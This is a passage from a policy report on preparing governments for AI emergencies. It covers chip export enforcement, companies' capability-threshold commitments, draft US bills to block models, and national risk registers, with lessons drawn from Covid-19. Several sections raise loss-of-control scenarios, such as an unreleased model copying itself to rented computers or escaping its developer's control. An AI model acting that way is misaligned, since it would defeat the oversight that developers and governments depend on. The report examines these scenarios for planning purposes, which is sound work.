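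Here the legal powers are strong, but few people can use them. In 2025, the Commerce Department had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, with one covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The department carried out roughly 1,500 checks in 2023, but these covered every kind of controlled product. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 servers at eight chips each.

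Authorities can respond forcefully when they find a smuggling network. In December 2025, federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Better detection could therefore help a lot, as it would have helped the internet provider that could quarantine infected devices but knew about only a fraction of them.

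Some members of Congress want chips to report their own location. This would help officers choose which sites to inspect and might deter some smugglers. But if thousands of chips appeared in the wrong country, somebody would still have to investigate, and one officer can't visit many warehouses. The department could refuse the buyer further licences without sending anyone, which would stop later shipments but not recover the missing chips.

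### Promises to act on a test result

Testing a model might show officials whether it would help someone build a weapon, which a compute report can't do. Several AI companies have therefore published capability thresholds, with safeguards that they promise to apply if a model reaches one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that these if-then commitments are attractive because they settle in advance who acts and how, and nobody has to predict when the dangerous ability will appear.

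There is some evidence that the commitments work. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. It released the model with classifiers to block such requests and stronger protection against theft, as its policy required. That July, OpenAI applied its own biological safeguards to a ChatGPT agent. Both companies added the safeguards without proof that the model had reached the capability threshold, which is sensible when tests are this uncertain. But both could still sell their products, so neither case tested whether a company would keep a promise to stop.

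Companies have since changed some of the promises:

- In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. It also stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks its framework tracks.
- In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its framework to models that might resist human control.
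- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards were not ready. It introduced public safety goals and regular risk reports, and argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on.

Anthropic's argument has some force. If one careful company stops, the others may train similar models within months, and the careful company loses its influence over the industry. But every company can make the same argument, so voluntary thresholds may hold only until keeping one would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Mengesha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and add that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

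Companies have slowed down voluntarily. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September 2026. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. These decisions are evidence that executives will accept some delay, but they are weaker evidence for thresholds, because the executives could end these delays whenever they chose.

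Some governments can now enforce companies' written safety commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalize a developer for violating its framework, but not for writing a weak one. The EU can also require specific safeguards, and its fines can reach 3% of annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

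### Who should be able to stop a training run

Anthropic took several positions on government intervention between June and November 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government needs a way to stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe, but warned against giving regulators too much power. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for considerably stronger powers than the bill contained.

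*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to count as catastrophic under California's SB 53. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court. No other agency could suspend a model.

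Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that sets standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators might then compete by offering the least demanding checks.

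The draft's most serious problem is that the department must prove a catastrophe is imminent before it can block a model. Blocking works best early, before thieves have copied the model or users depend on it, but the department may be unable to prove imminence at that stage. By the time it can, even a quick court ruling may come too late. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so the procedure could still work if the department has its evidence ready.

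There is also a reasonable case for involving a court. A government that can block any model it calls dangerous could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and mistakenly blocking a safe model could deprive people of a useful product. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws, but that revision would not change the test for blocking a model.

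In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve AI, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. According to Parekh's summary, government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Amodei intends to guard against arbitrary decisions by requiring the government to follow a defined administrative process.

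| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's proposal, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release or use of a model | Release or training |
| Level of danger | Imminent catastrophe | Dangerous abilities without matching safeguards |
| Who decides | A federal court | A qualified agency, through a defined process |
| Who tests | Evaluators who certify themselves | Agencies or licensed evaluators |

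Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. That would give an agency time to read a worrying test result and act on it. A wait is also milder than a ban, and a regulator may hesitate to use a drastic power on uncertain evidence, as the FDA did with rofecoxib. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. OpenAI's leaders publicly called for limits on the same day as Amodei, but according to Parekh they named no government role and no means of enforcement.

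David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

How much Sacks's objection matters depends on who the law would cover. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt nearly every small company, because few can afford that much computation. Capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers, are harder to confine to large companies, because a small developer may have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applies. A legislature could use computation to decide who must test and the test results to decide what happens next. That would answer most of the objection,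 but it would leave out small models with dangerous abilities, including ones that people can download and modify.

Anthropic may well benefit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That is a reason to examine those rules closely, but a rule can help a company and still protect the public. The leaked draft also suggests a different danger from the one Sacks describes, which is that a company that helps write the law can make it too weak to restrain anyone.

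No proposal had become federal law by early December 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In California, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

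### Whether reporting builds the expertise to intervene

Supporters of reporting duties can argue that governments must learn about AI before they can regulate it well. Officials who have read two years of reports should be better at setting thresholds and recognising a misleading test result. If legislators gave an agency without that experience the power to block models, it might block the wrong ones or be too unsure to block any.

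The American experience gives this argument only limited support. The expertise that lasted came mainly from testing models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a government institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the center to play a meaningful part in the reviews under the June order because it has so much of the government's technical expertise. By contrast, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls was responsible for the 2023 reporting duty, and there is little public evidence that its survey prepared anyone for those reviews.

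Expertise also did not lead steadily to greater power. The institute had been testing models for well over a year when Mythos appeared, but the administration changed its mind only in response to that model's abilities. Even then, the president ruled out licensing. The reporting duty may have made new powers less likely for a time, because its opponents saw it as a first step toward licensing.

This is a single case, and an election cut it short. The department never received regular quarterly reports, so nobody knows what its staff would have learned from them. The EU's AI Office should provide a better test, because the staff who receive notifications there can also examine the models and recommend action.

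## Government risk registers and the capacity to respond

A national risk register covers every kind of major emergency, from floods to war. The United Kingdom has published its register since 2008. Each risk is assigned to a department that has to plan for it, so in theory somebody is responsible for acting on every warning. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the register for more than a decade before Covid-19, yet the country was still badly prepared.

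### How officials score a risk

The public register is a version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess each risk. They write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its likelihood and impact on separate scales of 1 to 5, and expert panels review the result. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The July 2026 edition contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios.

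A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a score of 5 means a chance above 25%. The scores cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because these threats change faster. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood (5–25%) and 5 for impact.

In their August 2026 paper on planning for AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues object that this method leaves out the dangers that are hardest to predict. They write that the classified assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. According to the government's guide, the two-year period now applies only to malicious risks. The minimum likelihood is also very low, at about 0.005% over five years, so officials would have to be extremely confident that an AI disaster wasn't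 coming to exclude it on that ground.

The bigger obstacle is that the UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks separately from acute risks. That approach suits a slow loss of jobs or public trust, but an AI agent that disabled several hospitals' computers in an afternoon would be an acute emergency.

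Departments must consider how AI could worsen each acute risk, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier. But an emergency that starts with an AI system escaping its developer's control has no obvious entry in the register, so it isn't obvious which department should plan for it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the 2023 edition for leaving AI out of the acute risks, but three years later the government still classes AI as a chronic risk.

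### Influenza and Covid-19

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's public Covid-19 inquiry, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2019 risk assessment contained two relevant scenarios.

| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumed response | No countermeasures included | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

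Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, so its toll fell between those in the two scenarios. Neither scenario gave officials a reason to build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because officials found their effect hard to predict, and in the other scenario a little contact tracing was enough. When Covid-19 arrived, the UK had no testing and tracing system that it could quickly expand. It virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

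The smaller scenario was based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a related coronavirus. The committee that advised on the scenario had warned that nobody could yet estimate how likely or how severe a new disease would be. Hallett found that the health department made a significant error by using SARS as the only model, because this implied to planners that outbreaks of diseases other than influenza would stay small.

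Even the plan for a small outbreak may not have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan but received only an interim SARS plan that one health agency had written in 2003 and a different agency's internal plan for MERS, also a coronavirus disease. The register listed an owner and a response for this risk, but apparently nobody checked that the response existed.

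Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that officials could not reasonably plan for everything, so they aimed to identify general capabilities and adapt them quickly. She said the secretariat lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, because SARS and MERS had both appeared within the previous two decades. Experts across the Western world had nevertheless considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat.

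Hallett recommended giving less weight to likelihood and writing a wider range of scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given the government similar advice in September 2021. Planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The government is also reviewing how to use several scenarios for each risk, but will not start applying the results until 2027.

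The inquiry could compel evidence and examined thousands of documents, so its account of the missing plans is strong. Its evidence on how much harm better plans would have prevented is weaker. Hallett concluded that the UK might have avoided some of the harm to people and the financial cost, but did not estimate how much.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

Comparing many countries could show whether preparation generally helped. In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, and both later had Covid-19 death rates that were high for rich countries.

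Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well OECD countries handled the early months of the pandemic. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other more.

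These comparisons are difficult because countries with good laboratories record more of their Covid-19 deaths, and rich countries tend to have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023, *BMJ Global Health*) therefore used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, and adjusted them for age. They also accounted for national income, and found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

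That result held with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the study's researchers had also worked on the index. Together, the studies give a government with a high score little reason to feel safe, though they don't establish that preparation was useless. The index measured things such as laboratories and written plans, and a country can have both while its leaders act too late.

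### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with what a government must be able to do, instead of ranking dangers by likelihood. For example, a government can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the computers to be switched off. It can ask these questions without knowing how likely such an event is.

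Their method compares a list of capabilities with a library of nearly 30 scenarios. A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar cases, the researchers vary three features within each group. For cyberattacks, they vary whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the technology, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. Raters then answer five questions about each capability in each scenario.

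| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Could a competent government use it in time without preparing for it specifically? | Yes or no |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| How much would it improve the outcome? | Three levels |
| How much damage would using it cause? | Three levels |

The three yes-or-no questions are "gates", so a high score on one cannot hide a failure on another. For example, a government might have a very effective way to cut off a dangerous AI system but be unable to use it in time.

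In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13. If each of those 12 had a 90% chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that a government had all 12 ready would be only about 28%. The other 52 capabilities are still unrated, so the full number needed could be higher.

The pilot also suggested that governments could improvise more easily in some crises than in others. In 62% of the combinations rated for loss of control, a government would have needed a capability it could not produce without preparation. The figure for cyberattacks was 36%, perhaps because countries already have institutions that deal with them.

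Governments must choose which capabilities to fund first. Bringing the right institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the ranking rules the researchers tried. But when they counted only capabilities that could decisively change a crisis without severe side effects, bringing institutions together qualified in just 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination may therefore be worth funding first, but it will rarely be enough on its own.

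Mengesha and colleagues call their set of ratings "arguably underpowered" and treat the rankings as illustrations. At most two people, all members of the research team, rated each capability, and their answers were informed guesses for actions that no state has ever taken. The method identifies what a country would need, but it assumes a generally competent government and doesn't measure the country's existing capabilities. It also doesn't specify when to invest in a capability.

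The claim that one gap makes a response fail comes partly from asking a yes-or-no question. A government that could shut down most, but not all, copies of a dangerous model might still save many lives. The figure of 12 out of 13 is therefore a reason to look for missing capabilities, not a measured probability that a response would fail.

Planning by capability also doesn't remove the problem that ruined the pandemic plans, because somebody still has to choose the scenarios. The American government once used 15 national scenarios to decide what emergency services needed, and 12 of them were about terrorism. Its list of capabilities reflected that emphasis, and the government kept using the scenarios long after the threats had changed.

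A country can both rate risks and prepare to respond to them. Canada's national risk profile includes ratings of likelihood and impact, and Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* also describes an assessment of capabilities to find gaps in emergency management. The British government maintains stockpiles and expert teams for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of essential services.

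In 2026, the British government assessed 23 national response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is addressing the "systemic findings", but it has not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the capabilities are adequate or whether any would be useful against an AI system. The assessment measured preparedness against reasonable worst-case scenarios. If those scenarios omit an AI emergency, the country could do well in the assessment and still be unready for one.

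### Plans and powers for an AI emergency

China has gone further than the UK in naming AI as a possible source of sudden disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies. The guidelines divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after an incident.

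The guidelines follow the same four phases China uses for other disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. This should help in an emergency, since officials would not have to invent a procedure. But the current rules mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic dangers and to commit to safeguards at set capability thresholds. Their study examines laws and documents, so it can't show how well Chinese officials would respond.

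| Government | Arrangements for AI emergencies | Main legal powers | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | General emergency plans; AI treated as a chronic risk | Temporary emergency regulations | No named owner for working out what an AI crisis would require |
| China | National plan that names AI; guidelines for companies | Registration and security assessment before public release | No general duty to test for catastrophic dangers |
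| European Union | Code of practice with reporting deadlines and risk tiers | Restrict or withdraw a model | Limited reach outside the European market |
| United States | State reporting laws; voluntary federal testing | Mainly penalties under state laws | No general federal power to block a model |

The European code asks developers to estimate when they may build a model that exceeds the highest risk level of their existing models. This would give officials some time to prepare a response before the model exists, though the estimate comes from the developer and could easily be wrong.

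British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In principle, they could probably use them to order a data centre in Britain to shut down a dangerous system, but not one abroad. The procedure is largely untried, since ministers relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament during Covid-19 instead. The government is reviewing the 2004 act and expects to report in March 2027.

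Exercises can reveal such problems before an emergency. The UK recently held Pegasus, its largest ever pandemic exercise, and plans a national exercise in 2027 on defending the country during a conflict. The Cabinet Office's progress report mentions no similar exercise for an AI system that has escaped control, though a public report may leave out classified exercises.

Most other countries also seem to have gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Other evident weaknesses included emergency response and cross-border exercises. Countries generally did better at setting up institutions. The report was written by a Beijing-based group and warns against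 using it to rank countries, but its findings are consistent with the British and Chinese evidence.

### What a place on the register can achieve

Supporters of registers argue that a public list directs money and attention to dangers that politicians would otherwise ignore. Severe space weather, in which eruptions on the sun can disrupt power grids, aircraft and satellites, is a good test of this claim because few voters worry about it. It has been on the British register since 2011, and in 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%.

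The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) describes progress in forecasting. The Met Office, the national weather service, opened a 24-hour centre in 2014 that has a good international reputation. The centre's budget was about £6.7 million in 2025–26. The government has also committed around £300 million to a European satellite that should improve forecasts from 2031. Officials use the risk register to argue for such spending. UKRI's *SWIMMR Evaluation Final Report* (2026), on a forecasting programme, cites space weather's listing on the register as part of the reason to invest.

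This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the register influenced spending. Scientists and satellite operators had their own reasons to want better forecasts, and officials may cite the register to strengthen a request they would have made anyway.

Preparations to respond have advanced more slowly. In 2023 and 2024, the energy department asked other departments for their response plans and received few replies. Plans for electricity and aviation were the most developed. The government held three discussion exercises in 2024 but has never run a full simulation with local emergency services. It also hasn't decided what it would want the public or businesses to do.

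Forecasters can warn of a geomagnetic storm between 18 hours and four days ahead, but they can estimate its strength accurately only about half an hour before it arrives. An electricity company can protect a vulnerable transformer by switching it off, but half an hour leaves little time to debate whether to cut off customers, so advance planning is essential. The National Audit Office found that the Met Office had worked with the electricity industry on specialist forecasts, but that some other industries still found the information hard to interpret.

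It is harder to find a disaster that a country handled well because the danger was on a register. England's experience of coastal flooding is strong evidence for combining warnings with defences, but not for registers. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 307 people in England. In December 2013, a surge that was higher in some places flooded about 2,800 properties but killed far fewer people. Coastal flooding was prominent on the register by then, but the Thames Barrier, many of the sea walls and the tidal warning service existed long before the register was first published in 2008. Governments had set them up largely in response to the 1953 disaster.

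Listing an AI emergency as an acute risk would at least require officials to write a scenario and make a department responsible for it, but it would not guarantee quick action. Space weather had been on the register for 14 years before the government formally made one department its coordinator, in December 2025. The Cabinet Office told auditors that it would publish clearer expectations for lead departments by summer 2026, then moved the date to the autumn. A government that adds AI to its register could avoid some of this delay by naming a coordinating department at the same time and setting a date for someone outside it to check that a usable plan exists, a check the UK never made for SARS.
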